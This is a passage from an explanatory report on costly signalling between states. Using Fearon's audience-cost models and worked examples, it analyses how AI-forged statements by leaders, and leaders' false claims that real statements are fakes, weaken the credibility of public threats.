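# AI Forgery of Leaders' Statements and Costly Signalling Between States

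## How can a leader's public threat be believed?

Governments in a dispute often publicly threaten to act if the other side does not give in. Research on costly signalling, a part of international relations theory that borrowed its tools from economics, examines when the other government should believe such a threat. Since the 1990s, the best-known answer has been that a public threat is believable when the leader who made it would suffer politically at home for failing to carry it out. This answer assumes that everyone knows the leader made the threat. That assumption needs closer scrutiny now that almost anyone can use artificial intelligence to fabricate a leader's voice, face or prose, and a leader can dismiss a real recording as fake. How much the assumption matters depends on why threats are hard to believe.

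### Why plain words count for little

A threat is an attempt to convey resolve, a state's willingness to fight rather than concede. Other states cannot observe resolve directly. They can roughly count an adversary's tanks, but only its leaders know how much they care about a strip of territory and what losses they would accept to keep it.

The political scientist James Fearon made this hidden knowledge part of an explanation of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He pointed out that because war is wasteful, there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. In his example, two states bargain over $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30.

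Now suppose that state A does not know what a war would cost state B. A resolved B would lose $20, as before, and an unresolved B would lose $45, which makes war worth only $5 to it. A can demand $70, which either type of B will accept, or $95, which only an unresolved B will accept. If q is the probability A assigns to B being unresolved, demanding $95 brings A an average of 95q + 30(1 − q), which is more than the safe $70 once q passes about 62 per cent. So if A is 70 per cent sure that B is unresolved, it does best to demand $95 and accept a 30 per cent risk of a war that leaves both sides worse off than a deal would have.

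B can't prevent this just by telling A that it is resolved, because an unresolved B would gain $25 if A believed the same claim. Both types of B therefore claim to be resolved, A learns nothing, and A's demand doesn't change. Fearon proved more generally that if an announcement doesn't affect either side's payoffs, A will make the same demand whatever B announces (leaving aside cases in which A picks its demand at random), and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. Game theorists call such announcements cheap talk.

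Fearon uses July 1914 as his historical example. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that his government could not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect in Berlin, where Secretary of State Jagow had predicted three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, misled others about how far Germany stood behind Austria's plans, and to keep up the appearance he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary, Lord Grey, did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

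Costless statements can sometimes be credible. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, draws on the economists Crawford and Sobel, who showed that costless communication can be more precise when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer, and even enemies usually share an interest in avoiding war. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2024) argues that costless messages between adversaries can sometimes change beliefs, using a case in which Germany conveyed its position through private diplomatic channels and so risked nothing with its own public. Fearon also allowed for exceptions, since states that expect to deal with each other repeatedly may protect a reputation for meaning what they say. But a government that hears an adversary declare an interest vital should still discount the declaration heavily if it has no other evidence.

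### Tying hands and sinking costs

A leader can make a public threat believable by sending a costly signal, an action or statement that a state without resolve would find too damaging to imitate. The signal has to hurt a bluffer more than it hurts a state that means it, or bluffers will send it as well. Fearon listed five common methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making an announcement that will damage the leader politically at home if it proves false.

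Two years later, Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, sorted such methods by when the cost falls. A leader can tie hands, making it costly to back down later. This usually works through an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers, mainly at home, for making a public threat or promise and not keeping it. Or a leader can sink costs, spending something immediately that can't be recovered whatever happens afterwards.

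President Obama's words on Syria are a familiar example of tied hands. At a press conference on 20 August 2012, which Political Violence at Glance's *Evading Invasion* quotes at length, he said that the movement or use of chemical weapons in Syria would be "a red line for us". The statement did him no political harm until the following year, when the question was whether he would act. In *"Credibility" is not everything but it's not nothing either* (2013), on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, Fearon judged that Obama had already suffered some political damage at home for doing nothing about chemical weapons use earlier that year, and would suffer more if he did not follow through.

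Stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's soil is an example of a sunk cost. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, ask whether a nuclear power can protect its allies by announcing a commitment to defend them, or must also station weapons on their territory. The announcement ties the nuclear power's hands, while the deployment costs money up front that it can't recover even if no one ever attacks the ally.

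Real signals tend to combine sunk costs with tied hands. Slantchev, another theorist of coercion, argues that military moves such as mobilisation cost money whatever the outcome and also make backing down less attractive, since a mobilised army is more likely to win. The distinction still matters because a pure hand-tying signal consists only of words. A missile battery is on the ally's territory no matter who announced it, but a verbal threat is credible only if it comes from a particular person who can be held to account for it.

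### A crisis as a contest of endurance

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, gave a formal account of audience costs. He modelled a crisis as a political war of attrition, a contest in which holding out does more and more harm and the side that gives up first loses. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the model in full.

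Two states want the same prize, worth v to each. At every moment each leader can attack, back down, or escalate, which means holding out a little longer in public view. If either side attacks, there is a war and each state receives −w, where w is its own net cost of war. If one side backs down first, the other takes the prize, and the leader who backed down incurs an audience cost of c × t, where t is how long the confrontation has lasted and c is how sensitive that leader is to the audience. Each leader knows his own w but only the distribution of the adversary's. A leader with a low w is resolved, so each leader's resolve is hidden from the other.

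The model depends on the audience cost of backing down growing over time. At the start, any leader can back down without penalty. Once the audience cost, c × t, exceeds the cost of war, w, the leader will not back down. If war would cost a leader 20 and his audience cost rises by 5 a day, he reaches that point after four days. If war would cost him 60, he reaches it after twelve. Fearon simply assumes that the audience cost grows with time. Özyurt suggests as a reason that a leader who keeps up a hard line convinces more and more people that he is serious, which helps him in elections and future negotiations, so he has more to lose by backing down later.

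For example, suppose the prize is worth 45 to each side, and each side's cost of war is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. State 1 has a strong domestic audience, and if it retreats, it loses 6 for each day it has held out. State 2 has a weaker audience and loses 3 per day. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, neither side backs down after day ten. State 1's leader loses 60 by retreating on day ten, and State 2's leader loses 30.

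Fearon showed that a leader for whom war costs less than this final audience cost never backs down. A leader for whom war costs more is certain to back down before the last day, but outsiders cannot tell when. If the two costs are equal, the leader is indifferent between backing down and holding out. In the worked case, 60 per cent of State 1's possible leaders will never back down, against 30 per cent of State 2's.

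The crisis reveals resolve because the leaders who were going to retreat drop out one after another. Before it begins, State 1 sees a 30 per cent chance that its opponent will never yield. A weaker leader of State 2 might concede at once, so when State 2 does not, the figure rises to 43 per cent. It reaches 71 per cent by day five and certainty by day ten. State 2's estimate of State 1 rises in the same way, from 60 per cent to 80 on day five and to certainty on day ten. If leaders could retreat without penalty, those unwilling to fight could hold out for weeks to see whether the other side backed down, so holding out would reveal nothing about a leader's resolve.

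This kind of learning does not always bring peace. When both sides reach the last day, each knows that the other will not yield, and attacking is then rational.

The side with the stronger audience backs down less often, partly because its price of retreat passes the cost of war for more of its possible leaders. The pace of concession matters as well. Think of a leader in State 1 who is wondering whether to wait another day. Waiting adds c₁ to the price of a later retreat. It also brings some chance that State 2 gives up in the meantime, and then State 1 wins v and escapes the price c₁ × t that it would otherwise have paid. The leader is willing to wait only if State 2 gives up at a rate of at least

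c₁ / (v + c₁t).

In equilibrium State 2 yields at exactly this rate, which starts at about 13 per cent a day in the worked case. For State 1, the formula uses State 2's audience, and the rate starts at about 7 per cent a day. State 2 backs down in 63 per cent of crises, nearly half of those at the opening moment, and State 1 backs down in 19 per cent. The other 18 per cent end in war.

Fearon concluded from this that, once a crisis has begun, the publicly visible balance of military strength and interests has no direct effect on who backs down, while the relative strength of the two domestic audiences does. Democracies should therefore be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states can. He thought this might soften the security dilemma between democracies, the pattern in which steps that one state takes for its own safety alarm its neighbours. Whether real publics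 punish leaders as the model requires is much disputed.

Özyurt's own contribution is to show that, even on paper, a strong audience is not always an advantage. He keeps Fearon's game but supposes that each state has some probability z of being immovable, for reasons that have nothing to do with the cost of war. Such a leader might, for instance, believe that nobody at home would ratify a retreat. Everyone else is flexible and may imitate the immovable type. The side whose audience costs rise faster then has the upper hand only if

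v / w > z / (1 − z).

If the prize is worth half of what a war would cost, this holds as long as z is below one third. Above that, the state with the weaker audience does better. Its flexible leaders give up faster, so each day it holds out is stronger evidence that it never will give up. It therefore builds a reputation for stubbornness more quickly, which decides the contest when immovable leaders are common enough. Özyurt adds that an audience cost that is high at every moment always helps, and that only a fast-rising one can hurt. Fearon's conclusion therefore holds where immovable leaders are rare or the prize is large compared with the cost of fighting.

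### Bluffing and the risk of war

Fearon's 1997 paper modeled the two kinds of signal in comparable games. He found that in equilibrium leaders never bluff with either signal, meaning that no leader creates or incurs a cost and then fails to respond to a challenge. He also found that leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

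In Fearon's theory, leaders do not bluff. Suppose a modest public commitment were enough to deter challengers. Leaders unwilling to fight would then make modest commitments too, challengers would find it worth testing them, and modest commitments would stop working. Only a commitment so heavy that the leader who made it would fight can keep deterring challengers. Fearon noted that governments in real crises do not always reason this way, and he considered this a puzzle for the theory.

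The other result comes from the timing of the costs. A leader who spends 10 on a mobilisation has lost 10 even if the adversary gives way. A leader who stakes 10 of political standing on a public threat loses nothing in that case, so the threat is the better option whenever it works. If it fails, however, a leader who concedes loses the 10, so some leaders who would have conceded without the threat will fight. Sunk costs, as Fearon defined them, do not have this effect because they leave the value of fighting relative to conceding unchanged.

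Fearon's essay on Syria made the same point about a crisis then under way. Commentators at the time often advised presidents never to draw a red line they would not enforce, and never to use force merely for the sake of credibility. Fearon saw that the second piece of advice undermines the first. If a president will decide on the merits of the moment regardless of what he has said, other states learn nothing from his earlier statements that they could not already work out. An adversary can learn from a leader's public words only because the leader is penalised for breaking them, and that penalty will sometimes push him towards a war he would otherwise have avoided.

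Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, expanded this classification by noticing that Fearon's two types differ in when the signaller bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the signaller does later. These two yes-or-no properties give four combinations, and scholars had named only two of them.

| | Cost does not depend on later conduct | Cost depends on later conduct |
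|---|---|---|
| **Falls when the signal is sent** | Sunk costs: building a nuclear base on an ally's soil | Reducible costs: evacuating families from a threatened garrison |
| **Falls later** | Installment costs: keeping that base running | Tied-hands costs: a public threat |

Installment costs are future payments that a state has committed itself to, such as the upkeep of one NATO nuclear base, which Quek puts at roughly $260 million a year. Reducible costs are ones a state incurs now and can partly recover if it carries out its threat. When President Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba in 1962, he also evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantanamo. The evacuation was only a nuisance if peace held, but it would have reduced the harm from a war.

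Quek tested all four types of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over a piece of territory and rated how likely it was to follow through. He set the cost of the signal at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more believable only at the high setting, whereas reducible costs helped at both. Foreign ministries may judge differently from members of the public reading a deliberately bare scenario, although Quek cites an earlier study in which a highly elite sample reacted to costly signals much as ordinary respondents did. His respondents found a public threat with a low cost no more believable than one with no cost. Anything that lowers the cost a leader expects to bear, including doubt about whether the leader ever spoke, could therefore turn a costly signal back into cheap talk.

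### From the leader's mouth to the leader's punishment

In Fearon's contest the price of retreat rises by itself as the days go by. In an actual country people have to impose it, and for that several things must happen in order:

1. People at home whose opinion matters to the leader hear the threat.
2. They trace it to the leader.
3. They compare it with what the leader later does.
4. They punish the leader if the two do not match.

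The foreign government must also expect all of this to happen, because the punishment is still only a possibility when the leader makes the threat.

Each step could fail long before artificial intelligence existed. Özyurt suggests that a free press makes audience costs rise faster because escalation turns more quickly into political pressure. Under a censored press, fewer people hear the threat or learn of the retreat. Vague threats are difficult to compare with later conduct. Özyurt contrasts the first President Bush's explicit threats over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait with the ambiguous policies that he and President Clinton followed towards Bosnia, which left much less to hold either man to. On punishment, Fearon warned against the common mistake of assuming that a leader paid no audience cost because the public approved of the decision not to go to war. The leader still paid one if the leader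 would have been better off never making the threat.

Forgery makes it harder to tell whether a threat really came from the leader. Fearon's model leaves no room for this doubt, because each side always sees whether the other is still holding out. Outside the model, a domestic audience or a foreign government has to judge whether a statement really came from the leader, and the judgement that it did is called attribution. A forgery is a statement falsely presented as a leader's, by means of AI, editing, impersonation or a hacked official channel. A deepfake is audio, an image or video of a person, fabricated or altered with AI, so a deepfaked threat is one kind of forgery and a fake telegram is another.

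People can also make the opposite error in attribution, refusing to believe that a leader said something he or she did say. A disavowal is a leader's denial, true or false, that a statement was his or hers. The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake. Authentication, a procedure that lets a recipient check who issued a statement and that nobody has altered it, is the obvious remedy for both errors, provided that the people judging the statement use and trust it.

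A successful forgery circulates words the leader never chose to stake anything on, and an adversary may react as though he had. The liar's dividend, by contrast, weakens genuine threats. A leader who expects the public to accept a disavowal can threaten, hold out, retreat, and then say the recording was a fake, an option that Fearon's model does not contain. An adversary that knows this has less reason to believe the threat.

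## What does forgery do to a foreign government's reading of a threat?

A government that sees a clip of a foreign leader threatening war has to judge whether he said it and whether he would fight. In Fearon's theory, a real threat is strong evidence that he would fight, because a leader who would not fight has good reason to keep quiet. The possibility of forgery weakens that inference. A small model, made for this report with invented numbers, can illustrate by how much.

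### How much forgery a threat can survive

Call the government that receives the threat the target. It faces a leader who is resolved with probability p = 0.3. Resolved leaders always threaten in public, and others never do, as in Fearon's 1997 model, where nobody bluffs. When the leader has made no threat, a forged one appears with probability f, and it is good enough that the target can't tell it from a real one. By Bayes's rule, a target that has seen a threat should believe that the leader is resolved with probability

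p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The formula is easiest to understand by counting cases. Out of 100 such crises, 30 contain a real threat, and 7 of the remaining 70 contain a forged one if f is 0.1. The target sees 37 threats, of which 30 are real, so its belief that a given threat is real is 30/37, or 0.81.

The target's next move depends on the stakes. Suppose it gets 0 from conceding, gains 6 by resisting an unresolved leader, and loses 4 by resisting a resolved one, who carries out the threat. If the target believes with probability b that the leader is resolved, its expected payoff from resisting is 6(1 − b) − 4b, which is positive when b is below 0.6. The target therefore concedes only if b is at least 0.6.

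| Chance of a forgery (f) | Belief after seeing a threat | Best response to a threat | Target's average gain per crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Concede | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | Concede | 3.8 |
| 0.29 | 0.60 | Either | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | Resist | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | Resist | 3.0 |

Up to f = 0.29, real threats work as well as they would without forgery. But forgeries lead the target to make needless concessions, and an unresolved leader sometimes gains from a threat he never made. Above 0.29, the target resists every threat, including those from the 30 leaders in 100 who will carry them out. It then does exactly as well as it would if leaders could not make threats, and the chance of a fight jumps from zero to 30 per cent.

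The break is so sudden because the model has one target with one set of stakes. With many targets who stood to lose different amounts, real threats would lose their effect gradually. Where the break falls also depends on the chance the target had already given the leader of being resolved. A target that put it at 40 per cent would concede until f reached 0.44, and one that put it at 10 per cent would concede only until f reached 0.07. Forgery therefore does the most harm to threats from leaders whom others think irresolute, and these leaders have the most to gain from a credible threat.

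Here f is the chance that, in a crisis where the leader has said nothing, someone releases a forgery that the target's officials would take for real. It does not measure the share of clips on the internet that are fake, so a thousand joke videos of a president declaring war would not raise f if no foreign ministry would believe them.

### Checks that miss forgeries and checks that reject real threats

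Officials would normally check a clip before acting on it, and they can err in either direction. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) classifies such errors in a model of cyberattacks, where a defender sees signs of an attack and must decide whether to retaliate and against whom. A false alarm occurs when the defender perceives an attack that nobody made, a detection failure when it misses a real one, and misidentification when it blames the wrong attacker. In the case of threats, a target that believes a forgery has had a false alarm, and a target that dismisses a real threat has had a detection failure.

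At f = 0.5, the target would see 35 forgeries for every 30 real threats without a check. A check that exposes 90 per cent of forgeries and passes every real threat would cut the 35 to 3.5, raising the target's belief in a threat that passes to 30/33.5, or 0.90. To make the target concede again, the check needs to catch only 43 per cent of forgeries, or 72 per cent if a forgery appeared every time the leader kept silent. Baliga and colleagues similarly found that reducing false alarms of cyberattacks always strengthens deterrence, because the defender is more willing to retaliate when signs of an attack seldom appear without one.

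If the same check also wrongly rejects 20 per cent of real threats, the target's belief in a threat that passes hardly changes, falling from 0.90 to 0.87. The danger comes from the clips that fail, 16 per cent of which are real at f = 0.5. The target resists after a failed check, so in 6 crises out of 100 it resists a leader who has tied his hands in public and will fight. It is also more confident in resisting than it was before it saw the clip, because the failed check has lowered its estimate of the chance that he is resolved from 30 per cent to 16. The leader thinks he has given a clear warning, while the target thinks he has given none and that someone has tried to trick it.

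A rejection is least reliable when forgeries are rare. At f = 0.1, with the same check, 49 per cent of the rejected clips are real. The target still does slightly better on average by acting on the check than by conceding to every clip (3.9 against 3.8), because it no longer gives way to forgeries. But it now fights in 6 crises out of 100, whereas without the check it would have conceded every time and never fought.

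Byman, Gao and colleagues describe the same hazard in wartime in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023). When officials tell soldiers and civilians that their leaders' instructions may be fake, people may ignore genuine orders too. Game theorists have also modelled imperfect checks. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) presents a game in which a detector gives the receiver fallible evidence that the sender is lying.

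*SynCred-Bench* (2026), a test of misleading AI-made images, measured how well people can spot them by eye. Twenty university students looked at 100 AI-made items mixed with 100 comparison items. Individually, they caught 60.2 per cent of the AI-made items and wrongly flagged 35.8 per cent of the others. Majority votes of five students caught 63.0 per cent and wrongly flagged 27.0 per cent. If a foreign ministry did no better than one student, a threat that passed its check at f = 0.5 would deserve a belief of 0.58, and the target would still resist. If it did as well as the majority vote, the belief would be 0.63, just enough for a concession, but the target would discard more than a quarter of all real threats. Ministries have analysts, voice samples and other evidence that the students lacked, so a government can probably do at least this well.

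Better checking can also lead to more attacks. Baliga and colleagues give an example with one attacker, who gains a third as much from an attack as he loses from retaliation. An attack leaves a suspicious trace three times in four, and the same trace appears one time in four when he has not attacked. In equilibrium he attacks a quarter of the time, and the defender retaliates after two thirds of the traces. Then the defender learns to recognise a snippet of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in one attack out of four. A trace without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, so the defender retaliates after only a third of such traces, and the attacker attacks a third of the time.

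A digital signature on official statements, which proves who issued them, could act like that snippet. Suppose that f is 0.1, nobody can forge the signature, and leaders sign nine tenths of their real threats. A signed threat is then certain to be real. But of 100 crises, only 3 contain a real unsigned threat and 7 contain a forgery, so the target's belief that an unsigned threat is real falls from 0.81 to 0.30, no higher than if it had seen nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar formula for political recordings in general. Suppose 30 per cent of circulating recordings are synthetic, and a detector catches nine fakes in ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings. If nobody signs anything, the formula gives a 96 per cent chance that an unsigned recording that passes the detector is genuine. If nine tenths of genuine recordings are signed,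 the chance falls to 69 per cent. Signing helps the leader who signs, but it harms anyone whose real threat comes out unsigned, such as in a remark that a bystander filmed at a rally.

### Forgers who adapt

So far f has been fixed, but forgers choose when to forge. Suppose a forger wants the target to give way, perhaps because he sympathises with the leader's cause. If the target believes every clip, the forger will make one whenever the leader is silent. Then f is 1, the target's belief falls to 0.30, and it stops conceding. Once clips have no effect, the forger has no reason to make them and stops, which makes clips credible again.

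In equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its strategy. The forger forges just often enough (f = 0.29) that the target is indifferent between conceding and resisting, and the target concedes just often enough that forging is barely worthwhile. If the effort and risk of a forgery amount to 1 unit and a concession is worth 10 units to the forger, the target concedes to one clip in ten. It therefore resists nine real threats out of ten, and 27 crises in 100 end in a fight. If AI reduces the effort and risk to 0.1 units, the target concedes to one clip in a hundred.

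In this model, real threats lose nearly all their effect even though forgeries never become very common, because the target knows how easy a forgery would be to make. Sceptics about the danger are right that forgers stop gaining once governments discount clips, but in the model that doesn't help a leader who means what he says. Bluffing has a similar effect on modest commitments in Fearon's theory. Here, though, the leader need not bluff, because a stranger can fake the threat and bear none of the audience cost.

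The conclusion depends on the target having no way to check clips. If the target exposes 90 per cent of forgeries, the forger must make ten clips on average for each one that gets through, so each concession costs ten times as much. When a forgery costs 1, the target then concedes to all or nearly all of the clips that pass.

Some forgers want confusion rather than a concession. Byman and colleagues list confusion among the wartime uses of deepfakes, and these forgers gain when a government stops listening. Someone who hoped for a war between two states could flood the target with fake threats until it ignored the real one, and he would have no reason to stop once the target began discounting clips. In Baliga and colleagues' model, attackers pose as rivals with a reputation for aggression, because the defender is already inclined to suspect them. American authorities say Russian military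 intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. By the same reasoning, a forger who wants a concession would choose a leader whom others already think capable of carrying out the threat. Such a leader may face a higher f, although his reputation also lets his real threats stay credible under more forgery.

### The time it takes to ask

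A foreign ministry can telephone the ambassador to ask whether the clip is genuine, rather than rely on studying it. In the model with f = 0.5, a target that resists at once gains 1.4 on average. If it first obtains a certain answer, it can resist when the clip is a forgery and concede when it isn't, and it gains 3.2 on average. It should therefore wait for the answer as long as the delay reduces its gain by less than 1.8.

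If the answer comes within the hour, a forgery delays the target by an hour. The harm grows when waiting is dangerous, for example when an ultimatum is about to expire or when the target fears that the other side will strike first. A sensible forger would choose such a moment. Baliga and colleagues recount a case in which a government acted before it knew who was responsible, although the case involved computer intrusions rather than a leader's statement. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, it discovered break-ins at military computer networks that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

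The source of a threat is easier to check than the source of a cyberattack in one respect, because a leader who has made a real threat wants the other government to know it is his, while a hacker usually wants to stay hidden. If the target wrongly dismisses the clip as fake, the leader can send his ambassador to the foreign ministry or repeat the threat in front of foreign reporters. Most of the 6 crises in 100 that ended in a fight because of a faulty check would then end with a second, clearer warning instead, provided the leader notices in time that the target has ignored him.

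On the other hand, the ambassador's answer is only as good as his government's reasons for giving a true one. Suppose an unresolved leader learns that someone has forged a convincing threat in his name and that the target may give way. A private "yes, he meant it" costs him nothing at home, and he may be tempted to adopt the forgery. If every unresolved leader did so, the phone call would add nothing to the clip. The work of Trager on private diplomacy suggests that many would not. In his model a state that feels threatened can do more than back down or stand firm. It can arm, look for allies or strike first, so a government that does not intend to fight has some reason to avoid claiming that it does. The target can also ask the leader to repeat the threat in public, where breaking it would cost him something if his own citizens hold him to it. (A leader can also falsely deny a threat that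 he did make, which matters most for his standing at home.)

The number of clips matters too. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, observe that generating a fake takes fewer resources than thoroughly authenticating a recording. A foreign ministry can easily make one phone call to check a clip, but forty clips in a night could occupy the few officials whom the other side would recognise and trust.

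### What vouches for a voice

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which helps to explain why the phone call works. Snyder's 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, describes signals as declarations of intention that an actor can make at little cost, and indices as evidence of how it will behave that is too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. Snyder treats the pair as a forerunner of the later terms cheap talk and costly signals.

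Jervis applied the distinction between signals and indices to intentions, but it also applies to who is speaking. A leader's words have always been a signal, while his voice and face used to be close to an index of his identity, because hardly anyone could imitate both well enough to fool people who knew him. AI has made them easy to copy. An ambassador whom the foreign minister has met many times is still very hard to fake in person. Jervis also studied how states manipulate indices. A determined forger might, for example, try to imitate the ambassador on the telephone, so it helps if officials ring back on a number they already have or meet in person.

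In *Pyrite or Panic*, which concerns society at large, Wilde (2025) grants that a decade of progress in machine learning has made deepfakes easier to produce and harder to tell from genuine recordings, but he looks for the remedy in better institutions rather than digital tools. The reasoning behind such a view is that recordings never established facts on their own, so they may have mattered less than they seemed to. Viewers believed a televised speech largely because they trusted the broadcaster and because other broadcasters, which would have gained by exposing a fake, showed the same speech. A fake clip that no reputable organisation will vouch for then has little more authority than a rumour. Fakery is also an old problem, and the podcast *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025) discusses its role over centuries and the lessons of earlier changes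 in audiovisual technology.

One objection is that people may stop trusting the institutions. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* agrees with much of Wilde's case and holds that a system for proving where a clip came from is only as credible as the institutions that validate it. But it warns that the institutions that support shared knowledge, including universities, are eroding. This is a serious worry about voters, who may distrust both the broadcaster and the government. It is less serious for a foreign ministry, which can doubt the other government's general honesty and needs to know only that the person on the line speaks for that government, which embassies exist to confirm. It becomes more serious again when two states have closed their embassies or cut off contact, because the target then has to rely on the clip or on go-betweens.

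### Noise that helps

In theory, doubt about whether a message is genuine can improve communication. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) models costless messages from an informed sender to a receiver whose interests differ from the sender's. With some small probability, the channel replaces the message with a random one, and the receiver can't tell when this has happened. In the standard version of the game, a little noise can raise welfare for almost any degree of difference between the two sides' interests.

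Blume and colleagues trace the idea to an example by the game theorist Roger Myerson, in which the sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. Illustrative payoffs show how this can work. The true situation is A or B with equal probability, and only the sender knows which. The receiver chooses X, Y or Z. Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
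| **Situation A** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Situation B** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

Suppose pigeons always arrive. If the sender releases one only in situation A, a receiver who sees no pigeon knows the situation is B and chooses Z, which leaves the sender with 0. The sender would get 1 by releasing a pigeon in situation B as well, so the receiver learns nothing from a pigeon's arrival. The receiver therefore always chooses Y, the safe option, and on average the sender gets 1 and the receiver 2.

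Now suppose that half the pigeons get lost. When none arrives, the receiver can't be sure whether the sender stayed silent or the pigeon got lost, and Y is as good a choice as Z. If the receiver chooses Y, a sender in situation B gets 2 by staying silent and has no reason to release a pigeon. A pigeon that arrives therefore means the sender is in situation A, so the receiver chooses X. The sender now averages 1.5 and the receiver 2.25.

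Forged threats are unlikely to help in this way. In *Noisy talk*, errors occur at random, whatever the sender knows or says. Blume and colleagues show that their result can survive when the amount of noise depends on the message, but that noise still follows a fixed rule, whereas a forger chooses his timing and words to suit himself. Noise is also useful in Myerson's example only because honest communication breaks down when every message gets through. Public threats backed by audience costs don't have that problem. In the model with p and f, the target does best when f is 0 and never gains from an increase. Noise might help in private diplomacy, where messages are costless and honest communication is harder to sustain.

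### Forged origin and cheap production

A forged threat does not come from its supposed source. AI can also ruin a signal without forgery, by letting people produce as much polished text, audio or video as they like under their own names.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measures such a case. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert collected about 2.7 million applications for some 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and had a language model score a large share of the proposals on how well they fitted the job. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same difference in score was worth only about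 $15.

Proposals had been informative because tailoring one took effort, and freelancers who made the effort were more likely to do the job well. Afterwards the average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, but a high score no longer predicted that the freelancer would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better ones had taken less time. Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with no proposals for employers to read. Freelancers in the top fifth by ability won jobs 19 per cent less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. The simulation removes the signal completely, which goes further than the fall from $26 to $15 in the real market.

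Other studies of job applications had similar findings. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that the correlation between how closely a cover letter matched the job and whether the employer called back fell by 51 per cent after an AI writing tool became available. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not get them more interviews. It also found that recruiters who learned that applicants were using the models put more value on good letters written by people.

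In all these cases the employer knew who was applying but lost evidence of the applicant's effort. A public threat never depended on that kind of evidence, since a leader can make one in a sentence. A president whose staff drafted a threat with a language model risks as much with his voters as one who wrote every word. Easier drafting should therefore do little harm to tied-hands signals, while forgery raises doubt about whether the leader has anything at stake. Easier drafting may do more harm to messages that work partly by showing effort, such as a long personal letter from one head of government to another.

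The effect of forgery also depends on what other evidence the receiver has. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a freelancer's visible characteristics, such as reputation on the site, explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability, so employers who could no longer rely on proposals had almost nothing else to go by. A foreign ministry can usually look at troop movements, intelligence reports and the other state's past conduct. In the model, if such evidence raises the target's belief in the leader's resolve from 0.3 to 0.5 before any clip appears, real threats keep working until f reaches 0.67 instead of 0.29.

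## Which statements does the home public hold a leader to?

A foreign ministry that doubts a clip can telephone an embassy, but voters usually can't check. A threat is credible because voters would punish the leader for backing down, and whether they do depends on what they believe the leader said. A leader who made a threat can escape punishment if voters accept a false denial. If voters believe a forged threat, they can hold a leader to a commitment the leader had deliberately avoided making.

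### How voters learn what a leader did

Fearon assumed that citizens punish a leader who threatens and then retreats. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, asked why they would, since bluffing is sometimes the best policy and voters who share their leader's goals would have bluffed and retreated too. He argued that voters punish a leader when they discover that he pursued a policy they would have rejected had they known what he knew. The audience cost is the resulting fall in his chance of keeping office, so it depends on how voters make that discovery.

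In Slantchev's model, a leader's policy is either good or bad, and a competent leader is more likely to choose a good one. The leader and the opposition know whether the policy is good, but voters don't. The leader can either drop the policy or continue it. If he continues it, the opposition endorses or attacks it, and he can suppress an attack at some cost to himself. Voters then see a news report, which is usually accurate, and decide whether to keep him.

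Voters learn almost nothing from politicians' own statements in either a dictatorship or a full democracy. Where suppressing the opposition costs a leader little, the opposition endorses everything. Where it costs a great deal, the opposition can say what it likes, but voters learn nothing from its criticism because it wants office whatever the policy is worth. The opposition is informative only when suppression costs just enough that a leader would use it to defend a good policy but not a bad one. In Slantchev's numerical example, that cost has to lie between about 0.66 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

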